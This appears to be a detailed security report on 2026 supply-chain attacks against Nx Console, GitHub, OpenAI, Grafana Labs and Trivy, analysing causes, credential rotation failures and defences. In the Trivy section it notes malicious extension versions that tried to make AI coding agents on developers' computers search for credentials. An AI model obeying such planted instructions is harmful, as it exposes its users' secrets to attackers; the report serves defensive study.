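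Eighteen minutes was long enough because editors install new versions of extensions automatically. Raphael Silva of the security company Aikido told The Hacker News that the popular marketplaces impose no review or waiting period before an update reaches users. Turning off automatic updates is also risky, because most developers never update by hand and would keep running versions with known flaws. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) recommends turning off automatic updates only in high-security environments, and letting developers there install only approved tools.

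It is unclear how many people ran the malicious version. Microsoft counted 28 installs, and Open VSX counted 41 downloads from 21 internet addresses. Nx's telemetry recorded the extension starting in an editor about 6,000 times, but one computer could account for several of those starts, so the number of victims may be well below 6,000. Nx suspects that Microsoft's figure may leave out updates to existing installations, which would have been the main way the malicious version spread. Nx advises anyone who had automatic updates on during those 39 minutes to assume that the attacker has their credentials.

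### Four causes, four places to stop it

Nx identifies four causes and says that removing any one of them would have broken the chain.

The TanStack compromise came first, and Nx could not have prevented it. Because the malicious packages had valid provenance, Nx concludes that users' only defence is to refuse any version published in the last few hours or days, so that other people have time to discover malware. A researcher had publicly reported the attack almost an hour before the contributor's install, but npm was still distributing the files.

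The project the contributor was working on had this protection. Its settings told pnpm, the program that installs its dependencies, to reject any package version less than seven days old. However, pnpm has supported that setting only since version 10.16, and the project required version 10.14, which ignored it without warning. If pnpm had enforced the delay, the install would have failed and the contributor would have kept the token. Nx considers this the gap that mattered most for the theft. It says any delay would have been enough, but a one-hour delay would have let the package through. Nx now recommends an automatic check that stops a build when the installed pnpm is too old to enforce the setting.

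The third cause was the way the computer stored the GitHub token. Any program running under the contributor's account could get it by reading a file, requesting it from `gh` or searching the memory of a running `gh` process. Nx does not know which method the malware used. Nx's staff were supposed to run `gh` through 1Password, which supplies the token only when a command needs it. Nobody checked whether they did, and this contributor did not. Had the contributor used 1Password this way, the malware would still have infected the computer but would have found no stored GitHub token. However, malware like the program in Nx Console can also steal secrets from an open 1Password session. Nx no longer allows its developers to use `gh` directly.

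Finally, any core contributor could publish Nx Console alone. Nx had begun requiring a second person's approval for releases of its main packages, but had overlooked the extension. An approval rule would have stopped the malicious release, provided the publishing credential was available only to a job someone else had approved, but it would not have protected the token or kept the attacker out of Nx's repositories. The maintainer who read Microsoft's email did notice an unexpected release, as an approver should, but by then the extension was already public.

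Nx might also have caught the attacker during the preceding week. GitHub's audit log had recorded the deleted workflow runs, but nobody at Nx was monitoring it. Nx says that most teams, including its own, lack the enterprise-level systems to send these logs to a monitoring service. Nx now watches for deleted runs and requires each Nx Console release to be approved by someone other than the person who started it.

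### What the attacker took from GitHub

GitHub detected the compromised computer on 18 May, the day the malicious extension appeared. It isolated the computer and began replacing critical secrets, starting with those that could do the most damage. Its first full statement, on 20 May, mentioned a poisoned VS Code extension without naming it. According to The Hacker News, GitHub confirmed the same day that the extension was Nx Console. CISA added the extension to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 27 May, according to NIST.

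GitHub's chief information security officer, Alexis Wales, said in *Investigation update* (2026) that the attacker had copied only GitHub's internal repositories. The attacker claimed to have copied about 3,800 repositories, a figure GitHub called "directionally consistent" with its own findings. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the repositories contained proprietary source code and internal configuration data.

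GitHub found no evidence that the attacker had reached customers' own repositories or accounts. The Next Web's *GitHub confirms hackers stole thousands of internal code repositories* reports a broader claim from GitHub, that no customer data was affected. GitHub acknowledged that some of its internal repositories contain customers' information, such as excerpts from support conversations, and promised to notify customers if it found that the breach had affected them.

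GitHub does not explain in its statement how one computer gave access to so many repositories. The employee's credentials may have covered all of them, or the attacker may have used further credentials found in the first repositories. Either way, the copying was fast, since GitHub contained the intrusion on the day the extension was published.

GitHub promised to publish a fuller report after completing its investigation. The promise was still on its website at the end of August, but no such report had appeared by early December 2026.

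### The signing key for Enterprise Server

On 26 May GitHub announced that it was replacing the private key it uses to sign updates for the self-hosted GitHub Enterprise Server. Each customer's server uses the matching public key to check that an update came from GitHub. Someone who stole the private key could sign a malicious update that the server would accept, but they would still have to persuade an administrator to install it, because administrators start these updates by hand.

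GitHub said it was replacing the key as a precaution because of which repositories the attacker had copied. It did not say that the key was in those repositories or that anyone had stolen it, and it told customers that all the packages it hosted were valid.

Administrators had to install the new public key on their own servers. Servers without the key reject later updates, including security fixes, as invalid. GitHub also told customers to expect more frequent security updates in the coming months, without saying exactly why. Someone with the stolen source code could search it for flaws, so GitHub may have wanted to find and fix them first.

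### What the sellers claimed

TeamPCP, a criminal group that attacks widely used open-source projects and security tools, claimed the breach and offered the data for sale. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the group asked at least $50,000 for about 4,000 repositories and insisted that this was "not a ransom". According to The Next Web, it threatened to leak the data if nobody bought it. The asking price later rose to $95,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension*.

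On 13 June another group, Lapsus$, advertised 3,800 GitHub repositories and also threatened to publish them. According to Daily Security Review's *Lapsus$ Lists GitHub Internal Repos for Sale, Copilot Source Included*, the group said the data included internal projects for Copilot, CodeQL and Dependabot, and claimed that the breach had compromised 299 GitHub employees and affected 2,504,650 users.

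GitHub has confirmed the approximate number of repositories but none of these other details. Daily Security Review notes that several large companies have confirmed data losses after earlier Lapsus$ announcements, which makes it plausible that the group had real data. The 299-employee figure is harder to reconcile with GitHub's account of one compromised computer, unless Lapsus$ was counting people whose details appeared in the files. The Next Web says TeamPCP has worked with the ShinyHunters gang, and Daily Security Review says ShinyHunters is now in the same alliance as Lapsus$. TeamPCP and Lapsus$ may therefore have been selling the same copy of the data.

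### Two computers at OpenAI

The TanStack attack affected OpenAI more directly, since the malicious packages infected its employees' computers without an intermediate step like Nx Console. OpenAI said in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) that the malware had infected two employee computers. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* attributes the attack to TeamPCP.

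The attacker reached what OpenAI called a "limited subset" of the internal repositories that the two employees could access. OpenAI said the attacker took a limited amount of credential material from them and no other information or code. It found no evidence that anyone had used the stolen credentials, reached user data or altered its software. It isolated the affected computers and accounts, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the workflows that deploy its code.

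The affected repositories contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps for iOS, macOS, Windows and Android. A signing certificate shows who made an app, just as GitHub's key shows who made an Enterprise Server update. OpenAI did not say whether the certificates were among the stolen material, but it replaced them and re-signed all its apps. It found no malicious software carrying its signature.

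Only macOS users had to do anything, and they had until 12 June to update. OpenAI could allow them a month because Apple has a second check, called notarization, for macOS apps distributed outside its store. OpenAI arranged for Apple to refuse to notarize any more apps signed with the old certificate, so macOS would block a fake app by default, though a user could still override the warning. If OpenAI had revoked the certificate immediately, macOS might have blocked newly downloaded copies of the genuine apps.

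Before the attack, OpenAI had begun introducing a delay on new package versions. The two infected computers had not yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. The Nx contributor's computer had the same protection configured, but pnpm ignored it.

### The Axios incident and the signing workflow

OpenAI had sped up the rollout of these settings because of an incident on 31 March, in which hackers hijacked a developer's account and published two infected versions of Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the news site also called Axios, reports that Google linked the campaign to a North Korean group.

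The Axios attack reached OpenAI through a GitHub workflow, without infecting an employee's computer. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that the workflow, which signed OpenAI's macOS apps, downloaded and ran an infected version of Axios. The workflow had access to the signing certificate and notarization material for ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and two versions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

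OpenAI concluded that the malware probably did not steal the certificate, partly because of when the malicious code ran and when the job received the certificate. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway. A workflow that receives a signing certificate as late as possible gives malicious code less opportunity to steal it.

OpenAI traced the incident to two mistakes in the workflow's configuration. The workflow identified an action by a movable tag instead of a commit hash, and it set no minimum age for new packages. Fixing the workflow did not protect the computers of employees who could read repositories containing signing certificates.

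OpenAI retired the old macOS certificate on 8 May. The TanStack attack came three days later and exposed the new certificate, so macOS users faced two update deadlines within five weeks.

### How much each computer exposed

Three of the four incidents began with malware on an employee's or contributor's computer, but the attackers gained very different amounts of access.

| Where the malware ran | What the attacker is known to have reached | Signing material | What the company has not said |
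|---|---|---|---|
| An Nx contributor's computer | Several Nx repositories, with permission to change them, and the release of Nx Console | None reported | Whether the attacker obtained the organisation's shared secrets |
| A GitHub employee's computer | About 3,800 internal repositories, which the attacker copied | Enterprise Server key, replaced as a precaution | Which credentials gave access to the repositories |
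| Two OpenAI employees' computers | A limited set of repositories, from which the attacker took some credentials | Certificates for apps on four operating systems, all replaced | Whether the stolen credentials included the certificates |
| OpenAI's macOS signing workflow | The job that signed the apps | macOS certificate, probably not stolen but replaced | Exactly when the job received the certificate |

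The number of repositories an attacker reaches is a poor measure of the danger. The attacker at OpenAI reached far fewer repositories than the one at GitHub, but those repositories contained material that could have made malware look like an OpenAI app on four operating systems. The Nx contributor's access mattered because it included the right to publish, so one token let the attacker put software on the computers of people who had no other connection with that contributor.

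GitHub's breach shows the danger of broad read access. Few jobs can require one person to read thousands of repositories, and anyone who steals that person's access can copy them all in a day. Replacing passwords and keys afterwards stops further use of the stolen credentials, but the company cannot retrieve the copied code.

Other companies have had similar losses. In September 2026 the security company CrowdSec disclosed that someone had used a token linked to the TanStack attack to copy about 170 of its private repositories. The token gave access through a former employee's account, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub Repositories* (2026). In November 1Password, the password manager Nx had chosen to protect its GitHub tokens, also confirmed a breach. *1Password says hacker breached employee GitHub account and stole limited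 customer data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the intruder got in through one employee's GitHub account and obtained source code, but that the company says customers' password vaults are secure.

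## Grafana Labs, May 2026: one credential missed in the clean-up

Grafana Labs makes Grafana, open-source software that companies use to chart how their computer systems are performing, and sells a hosted version called Grafana Cloud. The malicious TanStack packages ran on Grafana's self-hosted runners, whereas at GitHub and OpenAI malware had infected employees' computers. Grafana noticed the same day, 11 May 2026, and began replacing ("rotating") the credentials it thought the malware had stolen. It missed one, which an extortionist used to copy all of the company's repositories.

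### Five days from theft to discovery

Grafana Labs published a timeline of the incident, from which the intervals below follow.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May, 19:21 | Malware runs on Grafana's runners and steals credentials | |
| 14 May, 07:21 | The intruder makes a first malicious commit through an account called grafana-delivery-bot | 2 days 12 hours |
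| 14 May, 13:28 | The intruder starts copying repositories | 6 hours 7 minutes |
| 15 May, 20:57 | The extortionist publishes a demand | 1 day 7 hours 29 minutes |
| 16 May, 08:30 | Grafana's security team learns of the demand | 11 hours 33 minutes |
| 16 May, 17:39 | Grafana confirms the compromise | 9 hours 9 minutes |
| 16 May, 21:10 | Grafana finishes suspending all its GitHub apps | 3 hours 31 minutes |
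| 17 May, 23:23 | Grafana replaces or suspends the last credential the intruder might have had | 1 day 2 hours 13 minutes |

The malware started about a minute after the first malicious TanStack packages appeared on npm, so nobody could have warned Grafana in time. A rule that packages must reach a minimum age before installation, which OpenAI was then introducing, would have kept the malicious ones off the runners.

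Grafana has not said what kind of credential it missed. Any workflow token or app installation token would have expired in the 60 hours before the first malicious commit, so the intruder more likely had a long-lived credential, such as the private key of the app behind the bot or a personal access token.

Grafana also hasn't explained what happened in the six hours before the copying began. The intruder may have been collecting more secrets, since Grafana later searched for malicious workflow runs and completed its list of affected secrets only after finding them all. The bot's write access would normally have been enough to collect secrets this way. *Two HashiCorp Bots Pushed Secret-Stealing Code to 12 Repositories* (Singh, 2026) describes an attacker who did so with two bot accounts at the software company HashiCorp, without merging anything. An intruder with such a bot can also steal the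 new secrets that a company has just created to replace the old ones.

Grafana attributes the original theft to the group behind the worm and the ransom demand to a "data extortion threat actor". The first group may have sold or passed on the credential, as Nx suspected with its contributor's token. TechNadu's *Grafana Labs Announces GitHub Breach Following Coinbase Cartel Claims* names Coinbase Cartel as the gang that claimed the theft. Grafana refused to pay, citing the FBI's position that paying a ransom does not guarantee security and encourages more crime.

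### Why the first list was incomplete

In an update on 19 May, Grafana Labs (2026) said it had quickly replaced many workflow tokens after the malware ran. A later review found that the malware had also compromised a workflow Grafana had judged unaffected. Grafana had therefore made its mistake when deciding which workflows to investigate, before it replaced any tokens.

To list every exposed credential, investigators first have to identify every job that ran the malicious code. These jobs are hard to identify from the workflow files, because a job may install the malicious package only as a dependency of another package. Malware can also stay on a self-hosted runner and read the credentials of later jobs. Grafana has not said whether it deleted its runners' environments after each job.

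Investigators then have to work out which secrets each of those jobs could obtain. Many companies, including Grafana, keep secrets in a vault, a separate service that supplies them on request. HashiCorp's *Retrieve Vault secrets from GitHub Actions* explains that an administrator can make a secret available to every workflow in an organisation by writing a rule that names only the organisation. Malware in any job could then fetch secrets that the job does not normally use, so the job's workflow file would not reliably show what the malware took. HashiCorp recommends a separate rule for each combination of organisation, repository, branch and workflow. That makes it much clearer which secrets each job could obtain, but every team has to supply those details for its own jobs.

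Grafana's timeline mentions a group of secrets called "ci/common". The name suggests that many build jobs shared them, and Grafana was still replacing them a day after confirming the breach.

Apps add to the list of credentials, because GitHub suggests using them for jobs that work across repositories, and a company that does so must store each app's credentials. Chainguard, a software security company, found that its automation also needed more than the workflow token to open pull requests that trigger tests, manage the organisation, and work from outside GitHub's build system. It says the only workable credentials for these tasks were long-lived: an app's private key, a personal access token, or a deploy key, which is an SSH key tied to a repository rather than a user.

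These keys are easy to forget. Mascellino (2026), in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate*, reports that GitGuardian found 4,802 private keys in public code that seemed to belong to GitHub apps, and 474 of them still worked. Of the apps they belonged to, 72% could read private repositories. Most of the apps had been installed only once, which suggests they were internal tools. One working key had leaked in 2020 and belonged to a testing tool that nobody had maintained for three years.

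A victim can miss a key even when it knows exactly which files have leaked. In the same month as the Grafana breach, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a contractor for the US agency CISA had put the agency's credentials in a public repository. The repository went offline within hours. Ayrey reports in *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live* that an app key from the repository still worked two days later. The key allowed its holder to read all the code in one of CISA's GitHub organisations, change its repositories' settings and register new runners. By registering a runner, a thief could have had the agency's build jobs sent to their own machine.

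The key was in a file among dozens of similar ones, and standard scanners would have labelled it only as a private key. To find out what it gave access to, someone had to match it with an identification number in another file and try it on GitHub. By Ayrey's count, CISA had to carry out more than ten different replacement procedures, across at least six suppliers, after this leak. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, sells a tool for finding such keys, but CISA did revoke this one within a day of the company's test.

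### Disabling everything at once

A company that cannot tell which credentials a thief has can disable all of them. After confirming the breach on 16 May, Grafana suspended all its GitHub apps in about three and a half hours. If it had done so on 11 May and kept them suspended until it had replaced their keys, the intruder probably could not have used the delivery bot. But at the time, Grafana believed it had already replaced everything the malware had taken, and suspending all the apps would have stopped the automation that depended on them.

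GitHub added tools for this kind of emergency in 2026. Since February, owners of large company accounts have been able to cut off their users' access tokens and SSH keys in bulk (GitHub, 2026). In June, GitHub let individual users revoke all their own credentials in one step (GitHub, 2026). Owners of single organisations can now use the bulk actions too. GitHub advises using them only in major incidents because they break automation, and warns that restoring everything may take months.

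These tools might not have stopped Grafana's intruder. They cover users' credentials, and the types that GitHub lists as revocable through its API do not include an app's private key. Someone has to delete that key or suspend the app separately, so a company could revoke every employee's tokens and still leave a stolen app key working.

Fear of breaking something also delays routine credential rotation. *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 64% of the valid secrets GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Choosing which secrets to replace first by checking only whether they work misses 46% of the critical ones.

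Since September 2026, large companies have been able to export a list of the credentials that can reach their code on GitHub. *GitHub Gives Enterprises a Full Count of Who Holds the Keys* (Smith, 2026) reports that the list shows each credential's owner, permissions, expiry date and last use. An administrator can use it to find tokens that nobody has used for months and remove them at little risk. The list includes the temporary tokens that apps obtain but leaves out passwords that developers have written into code. Smith does not mention the private keys behind the apps' tokens.

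### What the intruder took and did not reach

Most of Grafana's code is already public. Its private repositories held internal tools and some features of Grafana Cloud, and several teams also stored business information in repositories. Grafana first said that the intruder had accessed no customer data or personal information. By 19 May the company had found business contacts' names and email addresses in the copied files, and in June it reported that the files also contained addresses from old marketing campaigns.

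Grafana found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems or Grafana Cloud. It based this on logs from its vault, login service, cloud providers and servers, and from GitHub. Mandiant, a company that investigates breaches, independently searched Grafana's logs and agreed with its findings.

Grafana also says the intruder did not alter its codebase. Mandiant reached a narrower conclusion, finding no evidence of tampering in Grafana's public organisations or in the production repositories whose code reaches users. The intruder did make malicious commits elsewhere, and by the afternoon of 17 May Grafana had reversed all changes made through the affected app accounts.

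Grafana has not explained exactly what kept the intruder out of production. The missed credential worked on GitHub, and the production systems had separate logins. Grafana established that the intruder had not obtained the company's credentials for Docker Hub, a public store from which people download packaged software. With those credentials, the intruder could have published a malicious version of Grafana without changing its repositories. The evidence does not show whether the intruder tried to get into production and failed, or only wanted code to hold for ransom.

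Intruders at other companies have used deployment settings to get from the repository into production. Defang (2026), which makes software for deploying applications to the cloud, had installed a GitHub app for testing on only two of its repositories. On 12 November an attacker acting as that app pushed a commit and tagged it as a release. Defang's production environment trusted release tags, so the build job ran the attacker's code with the production credentials, which the attacker used to download the company's main database. The attacker did more damage with access to two repositories than the intruder at Grafana did with access to all of Grafana's, because Defang's app had permission to change deployment environments.

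An unrevoked key can also lead to a malicious release. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes attackers who used one to steal GitHub tokens and then published a PyPI package that installed a backdoor.

### The cost of recovery

Grafana has not said what the incident cost, but it has published figures on its response. Its engineers audited 280 GitHub apps, removing several and reducing the permissions of others. They scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering and completed 1,500 security reviews of pull requests. They did another 2,300 reviews in one critical repository to look for unauthorised changes.

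At 03:08 on 18 May, Grafana stopped all non-critical code and deployment changes. It began lifting the freeze eight days later, one repository at a time, after engineers had reviewed each repository and changed how it obtained its tokens. From 25 May to 2 June the whole engineering department worked on security. Mandiant's investigation ran from 1 to 18 June.

Much of this work was necessary because the delivery bot had write access as well as read access. If the attacker had only been able to read, Grafana would still have had to replace the exposed secrets and search the copied files for sensitive information, but it would have had much less reason to check thousands of changes for sabotage.

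### Shorter-lived tokens and separate organisations

Before Grafana unfroze a repository, it required the repository's jobs to get their GitHub access from a token broker, a service that holds an app's private key so that the jobs do not have to. Grafana has not described its own broker in detail, but meigma's open-source *github-token-broker* shows how one can work. It reads the app's key from a protected store and checks that the app is installed on the repository. It then uses the key to get a token from GitHub that covers only that repository and the permissions an administrator has chosen.

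Malware in a job can steal such a token but not the key that makes new ones. The token expires after an hour, so it would have been useless to Grafana's thief, who waited 60 hours. Faster malware, like that on the Nx contributor's computer, could still use it in time. Malicious code can also request anything from the broker that the job is allowed to have, for as long as the job runs. The broker is also a valuable target because it holds the permanent keys.

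The tokens expire after one hour, which can be inconvenient for longer jobs. In *Do not attempt to revoke token if it already expired* (2023), a GitHub discussion, a user said their jobs ran for about three hours, and a maintainer replied that the limit could not be extended. Such jobs have to request a new token partway through.

Grafana has also started dividing its repositories among separate GitHub organisations. An organisation secret is available only within its own organisation, and an app has to be installed in each organisation it works on. This limits what a thief can copy with one stolen credential, but only if the organisations do not share powerful apps. Mascellino describes a leaked key for an app that about 300 organisations had installed, and the app had rights to change their code and administer them. If Grafana installed one such app across all its new organisations, a thief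 with the app's key could still reach all of them.

Grafana Labs is moving archived repositories, which developers no longer work on, to a separate organisation where workflows are disabled, so nobody can use an old workflow to request secrets. Anyone with access can still read the code.

Grafana also changed how it publishes software. Since 27 May, its repositories have sent finished packages to a registry on Google's cloud instead of directly to Docker Hub. Grafana does not give a reason, but the change could allow it to remove the Docker Hub credentials from its build jobs.

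Grafana had made some of these plans a year earlier, after an attacker stole credentials through an unsafe `pull_request_target` workflow in April 2025. Grafana Labs reported in its *Grafana security update* (2025) that it had introduced short-lived tokens and separate vaults, and was working on separating its open-source organisation from its private repositories. In May 2026 someone with one credential could still copy the entire collection, and in June Grafana said it had only begun dividing its organisations.

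The 2025 attack had also shown the value of canary tokens, decoy credentials that raise an alarm when someone tries them. According to Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens*, that attacker ran a program to test which stolen secrets worked, and the program tried a decoy. Grafana's accounts of the 2026 breach do not mention any such alarm. A thief with a working GitHub credential can copy repositories without trying other credentials, so a company also needs to watch for unusual copying by its own bots.

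Grafana Labs' *How to detect vulnerable GitHub Actions at scale with Zizmor* describes how, after the 2025 attack, Grafana also began checking its workflows with Zizmor, a program that looks for unsafe settings. Zizmor can find a workflow like the one the attacker exploited, but a workflow with safe settings can still install a poisoned package.

In June 2026 Grafana promised to publish the technical details of its improvements within weeks. It does not appear to have published them by early December, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the division is complete or which apps still work across the new organisations.

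## Trivy, early 2026: a service account shared by 33 workflows

Aqua Security had made a mistake like Grafana's two months earlier. The company publishes Trivy, a free scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities and exposed passwords in software. In late February 2026 an attacker stole a token from Trivy's build system and used it to take over the project's repository. Aqua replaced its credentials, but the attacker kept some access and used it on 19 March to put credential-stealing malware into the scanner and into the GitHub actions that install and run it. The European Commission was among the organisations that ran the malicious scanner.

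### One token for many repositories

Trivy's API Diff Check workflow, added in October 2025, used the `pull_request_target` trigger and ran code from strangers' forks, as TanStack's size measurement did. A free workflow checker from the security company BoostSecurity flagged the weakness on 29 November, according to *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026). Proulx does not say whether anyone warned Aqua.

Unlike TanStack's measurement job, Trivy's had a valuable secret to steal, a personal access token for aqua-bot, the service account that ran Aqua's automation. Proulx found the same token in at least 33 workflows across Aqua's open-source organisation. The attacker later used aqua-bot to change several repositories, so the token probably gave access to most or all of them.

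One shared token is easier to manage than 33 separate ones, but a flaw in any one of the workflows could let a thief steal it. Snyk's *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise* recommends tokens limited to specific repositories. With such a token, the thief could still have damaged Trivy itself, but not the actions, which Aqua keeps in separate repositories.

Most accounts say that hackerbot-claw, a GitHub account that presented itself as an AI agent, stole the token on 28 February, but BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* gives evidence of an earlier theft. Just after midnight UTC on 27 February, a throwaway account opened a pull request containing code that read secrets from the runner's memory and sent them to an outside address. That address received its last message nine minutes later. Based on the audit logs, Trivy's lead maintainer believes the same attacker probably controlled both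 accounts. A timeline from those logs, relayed in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* on Stephane Robert's blog, shows unauthorised use of the token from 12:01 on 27 February, 15 hours before hackerbot-claw opened its pull request.

The attacker first targeted developers' computers. On 27 and 28 February they published malicious versions of Trivy's VS Code extension on Open VSX. These versions tried to make any AI coding agents on the computer search it for credentials. Early on 1 March, a script deleted Trivy's releases from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1. Thirteen minutes later the attacker renamed the repository and put an empty one in its place. Builds that downloaded Trivy from GitHub stopped working. Aqua restored the repository that evening, and its maintainers found no changes to the source code.

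### Replacing credentials while the attacker watched

Aqua Security disclosed the attack on 1 March and replaced credentials. Its *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not replace all of them, and that the attacker kept access through some that still worked.

The project's security advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), also raises the possibility that the attacker used a token that still worked to steal new secrets as Aqua stored them. This could have happened because Aqua took several days to replace its credentials and did not revoke the old ones all at once. Grafana, by contrast, had overlooked a credential. To prevent the theft of new secrets, a company has to revoke every old credential before it stores any new ones.

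Aqua replaced the aqua-bot token, according to Proulx, who had first reported that it hadn't. Scheduled jobs that used the token began failing on the morning of 28 February and recovered on the evening of 1 March. If the stolen token stopped working when those failures began, the attacker must have used another credential to delete the releases 18 hours later.

### The release of 19 March

At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attacker pushed a tag for a new Trivy version, 0.69.4. The tag pointed to a commit with an altered release workflow, which fetched malicious source files from a website whose address misspelled Aqua's. The workflow built the malicious scanner and published it through Aqua's usual channels, including GitHub, three registries for container images (software packaged with everything it needs to run) and Linux packages. The malicious files were never on Trivy's main branch, so Homebrew,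 a package manager that builds Trivy from source code, produced a clean copy.

The release job also received Aqua's passwords for container registries and the key Aqua had used to sign its Linux packages since 2019. If Aqua had required a reviewer to approve access to these secrets, the job would have paused for approval, unless the attacker could also have used the stolen credential to remove that rule.

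Aqua Security says it contained the attack at about 20:38. According to the advisory, the malicious scanner remained available for another hour, and one of the two actions was unsafe until about 05:40 the next morning. The attacker also disrupted the response, using aqua-bot to delete the public discussion where users were sharing their findings. When a new one opened, 47 accounts filled it with generic praise within 12 seconds.

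On 22 March the attacker returned and used a stolen Docker Hub login to publish two more malicious versions, which stayed up for about ten hours. The login may have come from the release job three days earlier. Also on 22 March, someone made internal Aqua repositories public. *When the Security Scanner Becomes the Weapon* (2026), on David Lindin's blog, reports that a script using a stolen service account token renamed 44 repositories in less than two minutes. These repositories belonged to a different GitHub organisation from Trivy's, but that separation did not keep the attacker out.

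Aqua found no sign that the attack reached its commercial products. It builds them outside GitHub, with separate secrets and signing systems, and adds changes from the open-source scanner only after a delay and a security review. In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, the maintainer itaysk (2026) apologised to users and said that no credential issued before the clean-up still worked.

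### How the attacker moved the tags

Many users run Trivy through trivy-action, an action that more than 10,000 workflow files on GitHub mention. It had 77 version tags. The attacker pointed 76 of them at malicious commits, as Aqua Security describes:

1. They took the latest genuine code and replaced one script with a version that stole credentials before running the scan.
2. For each tag, they looked up the original commit and copied its author, dates and message onto a new commit containing the altered code.
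3. They moved the tag to the new commit, so workflows that used the tag ran the malware the next time they started.

The attacker also moved all seven tags of setup-trivy, a smaller action that installs the scanner. Anyone who examined the history closely could have spotted the forgery, because commits dated 2021 or 2022 were built on a commit from March 2026 and lacked the originals' signatures. But runners do not check for these signs. Proulx adds that GitHub's public event log does not record tag moves, so researchers who monitor it would have missed them.

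Attackers had also moved tags in March 2025, when they altered tj-actions/changed-files. About 23,000 repositories used that action, according to Snyk, and the attackers got in with a token they had obtained by compromising another action, reviewdog. Their code printed secrets in the build logs, which anyone could read if the repository was public. The Trivy malware encrypted what it stole, so only the attacker could use it. In May 2026, attackers moved tags again on actions published by actions-cool.

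The only trivy-action tag the attacker did not move was 0.35.0. Aqua had turned on GitHub's immutable releases on 4 March, just before publishing that version. This setting locks the tags of new releases but not those of releases published earlier. The attacker also had little reason to move the 0.35.0 tag, because it already pointed to the code they were using as a starting point.

After the attack, GitHub's website labelled the altered versions "Immutable" as well. The label means that a tag can no longer move, even if someone tampered with it before locking it. Aqua could not reuse the locked names, so it published the genuine versions under new names, and users had to edit their workflows.

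### What pinning prevents and misses

How much it helped on 19 March to have pinned trivy-action to a commit hash depended on what else the workflow downloaded.

| How the workflow obtained Trivy | What it ran during the attack |
|---|---|
| trivy-action by any tag except 0.35.0 | The malware, then the normal scan |
| trivy-action by a genuine hash from after 9 April 2025 | The genuine action |
| trivy-action by an older hash | The genuine action, which could fetch the malicious setup-trivy by its tag |
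| trivy-action by hash, but set to install the latest scanner | The genuine action and the malicious scanner |
| The scanner's container image by digest, a fingerprint of its contents | The genuine scanner |

The older hashes failed because Aqua itself had called setup-trivy by tag until April 2025.

A hash also gives no protection if it belongs to a malicious commit. The attacker used such a hash to hide the change to Trivy's release workflow. The altered line seemed to pin GitHub's standard checkout action to a hash, and the commit message described the change as a correction to the pinning, but the hash belonged to a commit in a fork. Khan had proposed the same trick for Angular. To catch it, a reviewer has to check that the commit is in the action's own history.

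Automatic updates can introduce a malicious hash too. *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (Sharma, 2026) describes this at k8gb, an open-source networking project that had pinned trivy-action. During the attack, the update bot Renovate detected that the tag had moved and proposed changing the pin to match. The project's workflow ran the malware while testing the proposal. The tags were unsafe for only about 12 hours, so a one-day delay on the bot's updates would have kept the malicious commit out.

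### Why a scanner spreads malware well

A security scanner is useful to an attacker because many companies run it automatically on every change. It needs a registry login to inspect a private container image, and it may share a job with the steps that publish or deploy the software. Users also expect a scanner to read many files. In this attack, the genuine scan also ran, so the results looked normal.

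On GitHub's runners, the malicious action read secrets from memory. On self-hosted runners, it searched more than 50 locations for cloud keys, SSH keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It sent what it found to the misspelled website. If that failed and the job had a personal access token, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and left the encrypted data there for the attacker to collect. A runner that blocked unfamiliar websites would have stopped the first method, but the second might still have worked because many jobs need to reach GitHub.

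StepSecurity, where Sharma works, noticed the malware because runners were contacting a website for the first time. It then examined 767 public repositories. According to a summary on daily.dev, 45 of them had run the malicious code, and five of those had exposed secrets such as cloud or registry credentials. Most of the affected public projects therefore seem to have lost little more than a short-lived workflow token. The sample did not include companies' private repositories, where deployment keys are probably more common.

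A few valuable credentials can be enough for further attacks. On 24 March, malicious versions of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to language models, appeared on PyPI. David Lindin's blog cites several analyses suggesting that the attackers got in with credentials stolen through Trivy.

### The theft from the European Commission

The European Commission received a malicious version of Trivy through its normal software updates, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. On 19 March, the attacker stole a key to the Commission's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider. CERT-EU has high confidence that the key came from the Trivy attack, based on the timing, the kind of credential taken, and the Commission's use of the malicious version.

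The key had management rights over other AWS accounts belonging to the Commission. The same day, the attacker ran a program that searches for more credentials and tests them. They also created a new access key for an existing user to avoid detection. The new key could have kept working if the Commission had revoked only the stolen one.

Aqua published advice for users on 20 March. On 24 March, the Commission's security centre received its first alerts about unusual activity in the account and a surge in network traffic. The next day, the Commission disabled the stolen key and the new ones.

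By then the attacker had copied about 340 GB of data from the service that hosts websites on europa.eu. The data concerned up to 71 of the service's clients, including 42 within the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. It included names, usernames, email addresses and nearly 52,000 files from outgoing email. Most of these files were automatic notifications, but some may quote messages from members of the public. ShinyHunters, the gang that The Next Web has linked to TeamPCP, published the data on 28 March.

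CERT-EU found no sign that the attacker had entered the Commission's other AWS accounts, although the key might have allowed it. The attacker did not alter any websites or take them offline. CERT-EU recommends giving build jobs only the cloud permissions they need. Replacing the stored key with temporary access would not have been enough, because an attacker who can create new keys can turn a few minutes of access into lasting access.

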